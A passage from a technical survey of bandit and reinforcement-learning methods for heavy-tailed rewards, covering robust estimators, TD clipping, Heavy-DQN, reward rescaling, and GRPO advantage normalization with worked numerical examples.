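An agent also has to decide how often to try actions that look poor so far. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) agents add an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate and take the action with the highest total. Bubeck and colleagues' *Robust UCB* does this with a robust estimate. After s tries of an action, its score in round t is

robust estimate + v^(1/(1+ε)) × (c × log(t²)/s)^(ε/(1+ε))

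where v bounds the moment of order 1+ε and c depends on the estimator. An action that the agent has rarely tried gets a large allowance, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Catoni's estimator needs a small modification, because its guarantee starts only after a minimum number of tries.

The agent can pick an inferior action for only three reasons: it has underestimated the best action by more than the allowance, it has overestimated the inferior one by more than the allowance, or it has tried the inferior one too few times for the allowance to be small. The first two are so rare that they add only a constant number of mistakes over the whole run. The third stops once the allowance falls below half the gap Δ between the two means. Adding up the losses over T rounds gives regret of at most

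2c × (v/Δ)^(1/ε) × log T + 5Δ

for each inferior action. Regret still grows only logarithmically with time, as it does for bounded rewards, and with finite variance even the dependence on the gap is the same. Earlier agents that used the sample mean on heavy-tailed rewards had regret bounds that grew like a power of T.

Heavier tails increase regret through the exponent 1/ε. Bubeck and colleagues show that no agent can avoid this if it learns reasonably well on every problem with the given moment bound. They prove that for any gap Δ below 1/4, some pair of actions forces a regret of at least 0.4 × (1/Δ)^(1/ε) × log T in the long run. Their proof uses two actions that give the same prize and differ only in how often they give it. The table shows the calculation for means of 0.2 and 0.1.

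| ε | (1/gap)^(1/ε) | Prize | Chance for the better action | Chance for the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 250 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 625 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 6,250 |

In the last row, an agent would usually need thousands of tries to see a single prize and many prizes to tell the two rates apart, and no formula can make up for the missing data.

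If the gap can be arbitrarily small, the best possible regret grows like T^(1/(1+ε)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, this rate gives about 1,000 with finite variance (ε = 1) and 63,000 at ε = 0.25.

### Many related actions

When actions share features, the agent should use what it learns from one to improve its estimates of the others. In a *linear bandit*, each action is a list of d numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has to estimate the weights from noisy rewards, so it needs a robust form of regression.

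The dependence on T carries over unchanged, but the dependence on d is weaker than several papers assumed. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) reports that these papers treated an upper bound proportional to d × T^(1/(1+ε)) as optimal because an earlier lower bound had the same form. That lower bound used rewards whose moment of order 1+ε grew with d, which made the problem artificially noisy. With the moment held fixed, the 2025 paper proves a smaller upper bound and a new lower bound. For d = 100 and ε = 0.5, the factor that depends on d falls from 100 to about 46 in the upper bound, and is about 22 in the lower bound. The two bounds match when the variance is finite, but the right exponent of d for heavier tails is still unknown.

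Huber regression is another option for linear bandits. Its usual versions recompute the estimate from all past data in every round, so the computation per round grows with the agent's history. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) develops a version that processes each reward only once.

In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a user's profile, and the value of each action depends on that information. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent use a general class of prediction functions. To compare two functions, the agent estimates the average difference between their squared errors, using Catoni's formula for the noisy part. The resulting regret bound depends on the total variance of the rewards and only logarithmically on their range R. For an advertiser whose rewards are nearly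 always zero and occasionally R, this is a large improvement over bounds proportional to R.

Ye and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" in a weak sense, however, because they assume that the noise never exceeds R. Their first algorithm requires the variance in each round, and its central optimisation can be hard to solve, although they offer a substitute with the same regret bound. Their second algorithm doesn't require the variance, but its guarantee depends on the fourth moment.

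### Thompson sampling for stable rewards

A designer who knows the shape of the reward distribution can use it directly. *Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over the unknown mean reward of each action, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. The usual version assumes normal rewards, so a single extreme reward can greatly shift the distribution over that action's mean.

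In *Thompson Sampling on Symmetric α-Stable Bandits*, Dubey and Pentland (2019) adapt Thompson sampling to rewards with symmetric stable distributions, a family that includes the normal and the Cauchy. The parameter α is the tail index when it is below 2. They assume that α is strictly between 1 and 2, so the mean exists but the variance is infinite, and that the agent knows α and the scale. Stable densities have no usable formula in general, but a symmetric stable variable is a normal variable whose variance is itself random. The agent therefore treats each reward as a normal variable with its own unknown variance. An extreme reward probably came with a large variance, so the agent gives it little weight when updating its estimate.

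At α = 1.5, Dubey and Pentland's bound on this method's average regret grows like T^0.75. For a second version that also truncates rewards, the bound grows at close to T^0.67, the best possible power of T. Dubey and Pentland simulated 50 actions over 5,000 rounds, 100 times each for α = 1.3 and α = 1.8. Both versions had lower regret than standard Thompson sampling, Robust UCB and a simple agent that explored at random. Robust UCB did worse because it assumes much less about the rewards and so explores for longer. The comparison favours the new methods because the simulated rewards came from the family of distributions they assume, and the tail index was known.

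Shi, Kuruoglu and Wei (2022), in *Thompson Sampling on Asymmetric α-Stable Bandits*, extend the approach to skewed rewards and estimate the tail index α from initial data. They remove the skew by combining three rewards as X₁ + X₂ − 2^(1/α) × X₃. The mean of this combination is (2 − 2^(1/α)) times the original, so the agent divides by that factor to recover the mean. The factor is 0.53 at α = 1.8 but 0.12 at α = 1.1, and it approaches 0 as α approaches 1, where the mean stops existing. After the division, the noise in each combined value is about 4 times the original scale at α = 1.8 and 29 times at α = 1.1. The method therefore becomes useless as α approaches 1, and a small error in the estimated index makes the estimated mean even less accurate.

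### When nobody knows how heavy the tail is

Robust UCB needs ε and v to set its allowance even when its estimator doesn't use them, and a sample gives only a rough estimate of the tail index. An agent without these numbers can't tell whether a run of small rewards comes from a poor action or from an excellent one whose rare large rewards haven't appeared yet.

*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) shows that when rewards have finite variance but no known bound on their size, an agent can't do well on both easy problems and worst cases. If it balances the two, its regret grows like T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) when the bound is known. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(1/2) is 1,000.

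A very simple agent achieves the balanced rate by trying every action in turn for a fixed period, then always choosing the one with the highest median-of-means. With 10 actions and a million rounds, the trial period lasts about 25,000 rounds. The same agent also works without being given ε, and its regret then grows more slowly than T for every fixed ε above 0. At ε = 0.25 it grows like T^0.87, compared with T^0.8 for an agent that is given ε.

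No agent can make this hold uniformly as ε approaches 0. Genalti and Metelli prove that for every run length T, some value of ε makes the regret proportional to T, after adjusting for the size of the rewards. An agent designed for all rewards with a finite moment of order 1 + ε, however small ε is, therefore has no useful regret guarantee over any particular run length.

Tamás and colleagues construct an upper bound on the mean that needs no moment information but assumes the rewards are symmetric around their mean. To test a candidate value θ, the agent flips a coin for each reward to decide whether to reflect it around θ, and repeats this to produce many reflected samples. If θ is the true mean, each reflected sample has the same distribution as the original, so the original's median-of-means should not stand out among theirs. The highest candidate that passes becomes the upper bound. Its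 confidence level is exact at every sample size, and the agent's regret exceeds the regret bound for known moment parameters only by a logarithmic factor.

Pareto rewards are not symmetric, but a sample of them already contains fairly large rewards, which give some warning of larger ones. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) turns this property into a condition called *visibility*. The condition applies to any set of rewards with small total probability p. After about 1/p tries, the agent has typically seen none of these rewards. Visibility requires that they contribute no more to the mean than a constant times the standard error of the rest. If the agent widens its error bars, which are based on the observed spread, by that constant, they also cover the unseen contribution.

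Only the best action has to satisfy the condition. If the agent in *Visible Tails* is given the condition's constants, it matches the known-parameter rates for every ε, up to a constant factor. Conversely, whenever the corresponding condition fails, any agent with a guarantee of this type for finite-variance competitors has regret that grows like a power of T on some problem.

The constants are a serious practical weakness. Do and Nguyen show that Pareto rewards with index between 1.5 and 2 are visible for sets of probability up to 1/2,313. With that figure, a planned run of a million rounds requires a warm-up of about 1.5 million tries per action, so the run ends before their agent starts learning. For symmetric rewards, the warm-up is about 2,700 tries. A sharper proof might reduce these numbers, but for now the result is more useful for showing what is possible than for building an agent.

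*Visible Tails* also shows that when rewards have a finite mean but no higher moment, regret can still grow logarithmically in T, but its coefficient may be exponential in 1/Δ. In the proof's example, the worse action usually gives a higher reward than the better one, and its low mean comes from rare, very large losses. Halving the gap Δ from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies the coefficient by about 1.6 million. An agent facing such an action would keep choosing it for any realistic length of time, even though the action's mean exists and the agent's regret guarantee is valid.

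### When there is no mean to estimate

None of these guarantees applies at a tail index of 1 or less. The estimators' output then depends mainly on whether the distribution is symmetric.

Since averaging leaves a Cauchy distribution unchanged, the median-of-means of Cauchy rewards over k blocks is the median of k Cauchy draws. It converges to the centre as k grows, with a typical error of 1.6/√k. With 25 blocks per action, an agent comparing Cauchy actions centred at 1 and 0 chooses wrongly one or two per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent when it uses the sample mean.

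However, averaging within blocks does not make the estimate more accurate. If ten thousand rewards are split into 25 blocks, the median of the block means has an error of about 0.3, no better than the median of 25 single rewards. The plain median of all ten thousand has an error of about 0.016. The number of blocks in Robust UCB grows only as log t, from about 110 in round 1,000 to 220 in round 1,000,000, so a thousand times more experience cuts the error by less than a third.

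With still heavier symmetric tails, averaging makes the estimate noisier. Dubey and Pentland's lemma on averages of symmetric stable variables shows that the average of a block of N rewards has a scale N^(1/α − 1) times that of one reward. At α = 0.5, averaging 100 rewards multiplies the spread by 100.

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier*, reverse the two operations. Their *mean of medians* takes the median within each block and then averages the medians. If the noise is symmetric and exceeds y with probability at most 1/y^a, the median of m values lies within 4^(1/a) of the centre except with probability 2e^(−m/8). The block medians therefore behave almost like bounded rewards, and any ordinary bandit algorithm can use them. This works for every a above 0, but the bound on the medians grows as a falls, from 4 at a = 1 to 16 at a = 0.5 and about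 a million at a = 0.1. In tests with Student's t noise, the method had clearly lower regret than earlier ones. Zhong and colleagues measure regret from the centres of the distributions, since the means may not exist, and symmetry makes the centre an obvious target.

One-sided rewards have no such target. For a Pareto reward with index a below 1, the typical average of a block of N draws grows like N^(1/a − 1). At index 0.8 this is N^(1/4), so making large blocks 16 times longer roughly doubles the median-of-means. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that, for any Pareto index of at most 1, averaging more independent draws strictly increases the chance that the average exceeds any given level above the minimum. *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) extends the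 comparison between an average and a single draw to other infinite-mean families, including the Fréchet and Burr distributions.

The agent's choice can then depend on the block size. Suppose it must choose between a certain reward of 5 and a Pareto reward with index 0.8 and minimum 1. With blocks of one sample, the median-of-means estimate of the Pareto reward converges to the ordinary median, 2.38, so the agent takes the certain 5. With blocks of 100, the estimate converges to a value well above 5, so the agent takes the Pareto reward. More data make the agent's choice at each block size more consistent, but they don't make either choice correct.

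If the number of blocks is nearly fixed, as in Robust UCB, the block size grows with the number of tries. The estimate is then biased towards actions the agent has tried more often, as the sample mean is. This bias can reinforce itself, because a higher estimate leads the agent to try the action again.

Truncation has the equivalent problem with its threshold. If values above B are counted as zero, the average of the same Pareto reward is 4 × (B^0.2 − 1), which is about 6 for a threshold of 100 and about 21 for a threshold of 10,000. The formula for the threshold uses a bound u that is infinite here, so the designer has to enter a finite number instead, and that number determines the estimate.

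As its blocks grow, the mean of medians for a heavy-tailed reward converges to the reward's median, so an agent that relies on it maximises the median.

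## Learning values and policies over many steps

A bandit agent can estimate each action's mean reward from that action's rewards alone. An agent that acts over many steps needs the *value* of each state, which is the expected return from that state onward. It usually estimates one state's value partly from its estimates for other states, so an extreme reward can distort the estimates even for states where no extreme reward occurred.

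### How one extreme reward spreads

Many such agents use *temporal-difference* (TD) learning. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward R, it replaces its estimate V(s) with

V(s) + η × (R + γV(s′) − V(s))

where η is a small step size. The term in brackets, the TD error, compares the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It averages zero when the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation.

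Suppose the agent passes through states A, B and C in every episode, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. The estimates start at zero, and every reward is zero except for a single reward of 10,000 on the step out of C. The table shows the estimates after that reward.

| Episodes since the extreme reward | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 157 | 349 | 349 |
| 20 | 231 | 243 | 122 |
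| 40 | 115 | 59 | 15 |

The estimate for C shrinks by a tenth in each episode, but meanwhile it raises the estimate for B, which raises the estimate for A. After 40 episodes, the state furthest from the event has the largest error. If C gives a reward of 10,000 once in a million visits, its true value is only 0.01.

Large errors spread faster when states share parameters. With *linear function approximation*, the agent estimates each state's value as a weighted sum of the state's features. A single large TD error changes the weights, which changes the estimated value of every state that shares features with the one the agent just left.

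### A cut-off that grows with experience

Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, simulated ordinary temporal difference (TD) learning with 64 states and four features. Each reward was a bounded mean plus centred Pareto noise with tail index 1.4, so its variance was infinite. The learner's error did not shrink towards zero and at times grew, even though the agent used a small step size, averaged its weights over time and kept them within a fixed distance of zero.

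Their remedy is to skip any update whose size exceeds a threshold b_t, which rises with the number of steps t:

b_t = (u × t)^(1/(1+ε))

Here u bounds the average of the update's size raised to the power 1+ε. They call the rule dynamic gradient clipping, although it discards an oversized update entirely instead of shrinking it. The rule applies the truncated mean from bandits to TD learning.

As in the bandit case, a threshold b creates a bias of at most u/b^ε. The average squared size of the updates that remain is at most u × b^(1−ε), which limits their variability. With ε = 0.4, raising b from 100 to 10,000 lowers the bound on bias by a factor of about 6 and raises the bound on squared size by a factor of about 16. Cayci and Eryilmaz increase the threshold at the rate that balances these two bounds and choose the step size to match. The mean squared error then falls at least as fast as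 T^(−ε/(1+ε)) over T steps. If no feature is redundant, a different threshold and step size give a rate of about T^(−ε).

They also analyse an *actor-critic* agent, in which a critic estimates values by robust TD learning and an actor shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values. The table shows how much more data their guarantees require to halve the error, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the actor-critic agent, the error is the gap between the policy's value and the best possible value.

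| Task | Finite variance (ε = 1) | ε = 0.4, close to the index 1.4 example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting values, any features | 4 times | 11 times |
| Predicting values, no redundant features | 2 times | 6 times |
| Learning a policy | 64 times | 512 times |

These are upper bounds, so an agent may need less. They assume that some weighted sum of the features gives the true values exactly.

In further tests with 256 states and a tail index of 1.2, ordinary TD learning often made extremely large errors, while the robust version was accurate in every run. All the tests concern prediction under a fixed policy, so they provide little evidence about the guarantee for learning a policy, which is much weaker.

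The version for features without redundancy uses the threshold b_t = t, which requires no knowledge of ε or u. A designer could therefore apply it to a reward with no finite mean and get no warning. For a Pareto reward with index 0.8, the truncated average grows without limit as the threshold rises, so the value estimates would keep climbing for as long as the agent kept learning.

*Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) proposes a different remedy for a related algorithm, whose convergence proof can fail when rewards have infinite variance. The agent keeps a separate estimate of the mean reward for each state and action, and updates with that estimate instead of the raw reward. In the example with A, B and C, the 10,000 would be averaged over all visits to C, so its influence would shrink as visits accumulated. If the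 estimates are sample means, this remedy requires only that the mean reward be finite, but long-run convergence does not guarantee accuracy after a given number of steps.

### When rewards are harder to learn than transitions

The agent must explore as well as predict values. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) shows that heavy tails make mean rewards harder to estimate than *transition probabilities*, the chances of reaching each next state. Theoretical work on exploration usually treats rewards as the easier part and concentrates on the transition probabilities. A transition either happens or doesn't, so after n tries the error in its estimated probability is of order n^(−1/2), regardless of the rewards. The error in an estimated mean reward shrinks only like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is slower whenever ε is below 1.

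They start from UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps error bars around every transition probability and mean reward and plans for the most favourable environment within them. Their *Heavy-UCRL2* replaces the sample mean of the rewards with a robust estimate and adjusts the error bars to match. Its regret over T steps grows like

D × S × √(A × T) + (S × A × T)^(1/(1+ε))

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the expected time to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The first term is the cost of learning transitions and the second is the cost of learning rewards.

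For any ε below 1, the second term eventually dominates. With 20 states, 4 actions and D = 20, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it overtakes the first after about 40,000 steps at ε = 0.25 and about six billion at ε = 0.5. Zhuang and Sui also prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(1/(1+ε)).

If UCRL2 keeps using the sample mean, error bars wide enough to be valid make the agent explore almost at random, but error bars as narrow as those for bounded rewards can let it settle on a poor policy after an unlucky start.

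*Heavy-Q-Learning* needs no model of the transitions. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state with TD updates that assume the agent will act optimally afterwards. The heavy-tailed version counts a reward as zero if it exceeds a threshold, which rises with the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. It also adds a larger exploration bonus. Zhuang and Sui truncate rewards this way because median-of-means would have to go back over the whole history at each step. The designer must supply ε, a moment bound, and the largest possible mean reward.

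*Heavy-DQN* applies the same idea to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values. The agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so it groups similar states with a hash function and counts the number of times n it has taken each action in each group. The threshold is (C × n)^(1/(1+ε)), where the designer tunes C.

Zhuang and Sui tested the first two algorithms on two small artificial environments, with symmetric stable rewards of index 1.1 and 30 random seeds. Ordinary Q-learning and a Bayesian method designed for light tails collected more reward early on but stayed with inferior policies, and both new algorithms overtook them. For Heavy-DQN, Zhuang and Sui added noise of the same index and scale 5 to MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Over 24 seeds, Heavy-DQN approached the best policy,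 while a DQN with unclipped rewards and one with rewards clipped to the range −5 to 5 did not.

The best setting in that test was C = 0.015 with ε = 0.05, which gives a threshold of about 1.5 after 100 visits and 13 after 1,000. With noise of scale 5, the agent must have counted about four in five of its rewards as zero around the hundredth visit. This did little harm because the noise was symmetric, so the agent discarded large gains and large losses about equally often. None of the experiments covers cases where the extreme rewards lie on one side and make up much of the mean.

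### Newer guarantees and what they assume

The algorithms with proven bounds keep a separate entry for every state and action, which is impractical in large environments. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, assume that mean rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. Their agent uses Huber regression for the rewards and ordinary weighted regression for the next state's value, which is safe because it caps its value estimates. Over K episodes of H steps, the worst-case regret grows like

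d × H × K^(1/(1+ε)) + d × √(H³ × K)

and they prove a matching lower bound.

The bound of Huang and colleagues also improves when rewards are predictable, because it depends on how far rewards deviate from their mean. Truncation thresholds depend instead on the size of the rewards, so an action that always gives a reward of 100 is treated like one with large random swings, even though its deviations are zero. The bound requires a stronger assumption because the agent has to estimate the size of the deviations from data. The noise must have a finite moment of some order above 1+ε, so noise with tail index 1.5 satisfies the assumption for any ε below 0.5, but not for 0.5 itself.

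Rewards may also change over time, or an adversary may choose them. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't need to know whether this is happening. Its regret over T episodes is of order log T if the loss distributions are fixed and of order T^(1/(1+ε)) otherwise. The agent skips losses above a threshold and corrects for the resulting bias. The losses must have a finite moment of order 1+ε, and the designer has to supply both ε and a bound on that moment. If the transitions are also unknown, the regret for fixed distributions rises to order (log T)², and a truncated average of the losses has to stay nonnegative so that the direction of the bias is known.

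The method in *Quantile of Means* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2026) needs no such inputs. Its agent minimises losses. For every step, state and action, the agent assigns its observations in rotation to B separate datasets, computes a slightly reduced average of each, and uses the 1/65 quantile of these averages. A low estimate of a loss is optimistic, so the agent tries actions it knows little about without an exploration bonus.

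The proof that the estimates are optimistic uses the fact that, for nonnegative losses with a finite mean, each reduced average falls below the true mean with probability at least 1/13, however heavy the tail. With enough datasets, the low quantile is then almost certainly below the true mean too. Proving that the estimate is not far too low requires stronger assumptions. The main theorem requires bounded total losses, and an extension allows nonnegative losses with finite variance, so neither covers losses with a tail index of 1.5, whose variance is infinite.

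The method handles rare huge losses but not rare huge gains. Sample averages of such gains usually fall below the true mean, so an agent that seeks them will tend to underestimate them. The method may also need a lot of data. With 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, 100,000 episodes and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the number of datasets, B, is about 600, so the agent has to try an action 600 times at a given step and state before each dataset has one observation.

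### Clipping, rescaling and symlog targets

Designers of deep reinforcement learning systems seldom use these algorithms, but they routinely compress large rewards. Zhuang and Sui note that many implementations clip each reward to a fixed range, or keep only its sign. Designers do this to stabilize the network's training, but in effect they also choose an estimator whose bias more data won't remove. A threshold that rises with experience includes more of the tail over time, so the estimate can converge to the mean if there is one, whereas a fixed range always cuts off the same extremes. If an agent clips rewards to between −1 and 1, ten rewards of 1 count for ten times as much as one reward of 1,000.

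*Value rescaling* compresses the learning target instead of the reward. The network learns a transformed value such as

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1)

and the agent applies the inverse of h whenever it needs a value on the original scale. *Symlog* targets work in the same way with h(x) = sign(x) × log(|x| + 1).

Inverting the transform h recovers returns exactly if they are deterministic. When returns are random, a network trained on squared error learns the average of h(G), and inverting that average does not give the mean of G. For positive returns, the result is always lower than the mean because h grows more slowly as returns get larger.

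The next table applies this to two choices. In the first, the agent compares a guaranteed reward of 2.5 with a Pareto reward of index 1.5 and minimum 1, which has mean 3. In the second, it compares a guaranteed reward of 5 with a Pareto reward of index 0.8, which has an infinite mean. The table gives the values of the Pareto rewards with any rescaling undone.

| Treatment | Pareto value, index 1.5 | Choice against 2.5 | Pareto value, index 0.8 | Choice against 5 |
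|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | Pareto | infinite | Pareto |
| Clip to [−1, 1] | 1.0 | tie | 1.0 | tie |
| Clip to [−5, 5] | 2.1 | certain | 2.9 | certain |
| Square-root rescaling | 2.3 | certain | 7.7 | Pareto |
| Symlog | 2.1 | certain | 3.9 | certain |

In the first choice, clipping to [−5, 5] and both rescalings reverse the ranking by mean, and more data would not correct this. In the second, the two rescalings give different rankings. Each makes the agent's choices stable, which is an advantage when the mean is infinite, but those choices depend on a function that someone probably picked to help a network train. Some versions of value rescaling add a small multiple of x to h so that the inverse behaves well, which makes the average of h(G) infinite again at index 0.8.

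A network can keep its numbers small without this bias by predicting a probability for each of a set of bins and taking the probability-weighted average of the bins' values on the original scale. This average matches the mean return as long as all returns fall within the range of the bins.

### Policy gradients and importance weights

Many agents adjust their policy directly, raising the probability of actions that do better than expected and lowering the probability of actions that do worse. The size of each update, or *gradient*, is proportional to the action's *advantage*, which is its return minus the expected return, so an extreme return can produce an extreme change in the policy.

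*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) measures the gradients in PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each round of training can move the policy. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. The advantages were the source, because the gradients were not heavy-tailed once the researchers divided the advantages out. The outliers were mainly negative advantages, where an action did far worse than the agent predicted. The environment's returns may not have been heavy-tailed, because advantages also depend on the agent's value estimates, which can be badly wrong.

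In the same experiments, tails were heavier when the agent learned from data that an earlier version of its policy had collected. To correct for the mismatch, the agent multiplies each result by an *importance weight*, the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. These weights can create extremes even if every reward is bounded. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.75. Each step then has a weight of 1.5 or 0.5, and an episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights. These are the same random factors as in the earlier example of a randomly discounted return, so after 100 steps a typical episode has almost no weight, and a few extremely rare episodes account for most of the average.

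PPO treats each step separately and clips the weights, but only on one side. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) examine the same clipping rule in a related method in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. If the upper limit is 1.2 and a result has weight 5, an advantage of +10 contributes 12 to the objective, but an advantage of −10 contributes −50, because the upper limit does not apply to negative advantages. Most of the outliers in the PPO experiments also occurred at negative advantages.

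The *log-sum-exponential estimator* limits the influence of extreme rewards and extreme weights together. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, developed it for bandit data with positive rewards that another policy collected. If z_i is the i-th reward times its weight, the estimate is

(1/λ) × log((e^(λz_1) + … + e^(λz_n))/n)

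for some negative λ. A very large z_i makes its exponential almost zero, so its exact size stops mattering. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, λ = −0.1 gives 4.8, and the answer is still 4.8 if the last value is a million. As λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the ordinary average.

In a test on Pareto values with index 1.5 and mean 1, with 1,000 samples per estimate, the mean squared error was 0.06 for this estimator and 1.02 for the sample mean. The sample mean's true variance is infinite here, so its measured error depends partly on which extreme values turned up in the 10,000 runs. The new estimator was too low by about 0.16 at every sample size because λ stayed at −0.1. Behnamnia and colleagues show that the bias vanishes if λ shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate as data accumulate. The regret of the policy learned from the data then falls like n^(−ε/(1+ε)) if the weighted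 reward has a finite moment of order 1+ε.

When the return has no finite mean, the estimate depends strongly on λ. For a Pareto variable with index 0.8 and minimum 1, the estimate converges to 4.0 at λ = −0.1 and to 7.8 at λ = −0.01. An agent offered a certain 5 instead would take it in the first case and refuse it in the second.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for training language models, calculates advantages by comparing responses to the same prompt instead of learning values. The model produces a group of responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the mean of the group's rewards, divided by their standard deviation. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how GRPO then multiplies each advantage by an importance weight, which can still introduce extreme values.

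The division caps the advantage. Suppose one reward lies a distance d above the group mean. The other G − 1 rewards must lie below it by d in total, and their squared distances add up to at least d²/(G − 1). The variance, with divisor G, is therefore at least

(d² + d²/(G − 1))/G = d²/(G − 1)

so the standard deviation is at least d/√(G − 1), and the advantage is at most √(G − 1). For a group of 8 the cap is about 2.65, however large the reward. (With divisor G − 1 in the variance, it is about 2.47.)

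Li and colleagues prove this cap and show how it affects the other responses. Among eight responses with rewards 1 to 8, the one with reward 7 has an advantage of 1.09 and the one with reward 1 has an advantage of −1.53. If the highest reward rises from 8 to 1,000, that response's advantage becomes 2.65, and the advantages of the other two become −0.37 and −0.39. Training now discourages a good response almost as strongly as the worst one. As the extreme reward grows, the differences between the other responses' advantages shrink toward zero.

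The division also discards the scale of the rewards. In a group with seven rewards of zero, an eighth reward of 1 gives the same advantages as one of 1,000. This can reverse the ranking of strategies by mean reward, as clipping can. Suppose a model has a safe strategy that always earns 10 and a risky one that earns 1,000 once in 50 tries and otherwise nothing. The risky strategy has a mean of 20. In a group with four responses of each kind, there is a 92 per cent chance that no risky response succeeds. Every safe response then has an advantage of 1 and every risky one −1. When one risky response succeeds, the four risky responses have an average advantage of only 0.37. Over many groups, the risky strategy's average advantage is about −0.89, so training moves the model towards the safe strategy, which has half the mean reward.

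*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the same example, it favours the risky strategy on average. But it has no cap, so a single erroneous reward of a million would enter the update at nearly full size.

Some recent methods replace the group mean with the median. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) does this for small groups, where one high reward can pull the mean above a good response's reward and make that response's advantage negative, as happened to the reward of 7. It subtracts the median from each reward and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. The model generates one extra response so that the group has an odd size, and training ignores the median response, whose advantage is zero.

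The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Responses used per prompt | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with the median version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 84.6% |

The gain is large for very small groups and almost disappears for groups of 8. These are mathematics tasks without extreme rewards, so the results support the median as a way to reduce noise in small groups but don't test whether it helps with heavy tails.

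The formula may work poorly with heavy tails. For nine responses with rewards 1 to 8 and 1,000, the median is 5 and the median absolute deviation is 2. The first eight responses get sensible advantages between −2 and 1.5, but the last gets about 498. If more than half of the rewards are equal, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the size of the advantages depends on the small constant that Kim adds to prevent division by zero.

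Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for any method that subtracts a robust centre and divides all the differences by one common scale. As one reward grows without limit, either its own advantage also grows without limit or the differences among the others vanish. Their solution is to compress each difference u from the centre before dividing, using

u/√(1 + (u/κ)²)

which is close to u for small differences and never exceeds κ. With κ = 5, the reward of 1,000 counts as just under 5 above the centre, and the other responses remain distinguishable.

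They report that the method did better than a standard GRPO-style method on mathematical reasoning, summarisation and labelling tool calls, and was more stable when they deliberately corrupted some rewards. Corrupted rewards are errors, so a method that shrinks them should do well. But it would shrink a real reward of 1,000 just as much, and in the two-strategy example it would still favour the safe strategy.

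## Learning the whole distribution of returns

Clipping, rescaling and truncation discard part of the tail before the agent learns from it. *Distributional reinforcement learning* keeps more of the tail by learning an approximation to the whole distribution of the return for each state and action. That distribution exists for Pareto rewards of any tail index, so the agent has a definite target even when the return has no mean. However, most distributional agents still pick the action whose learned distribution has the highest average, so an undefined mean is still a problem when they choose actions.

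### Fixed bins and learned quantiles

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so the agent stores a finite list of possible returns, each with a probability. Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues (2026) point out in *φTD* that the two standard methods each fix either the returns or the probabilities and learn the other.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced C51, which fixes the possible values of the return in advance. The designer chooses a lower and an upper limit, the agent spaces 51 values evenly between them, and a neural network learns the probability of each value. After a step with reward R, the agent takes the learned distribution for the next state, multiplies every value by γ and adds R. The results usually fall between the fixed values, so the agent splits each probability between the two nearest ones. For example, a return of 7 between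 fixed values of 0 and 10 puts 70 per cent of its probability on 10 and 30 per cent on 0. This split preserves the average for returns within the range, as *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The agent assigns the probability of any return beyond the range to the nearest limit.

QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), fixes the probabilities. It learns m values that each carry probability 1/m, and the i-th value approximates the quantile at level

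τ_i = (2i − 1)/(2m)

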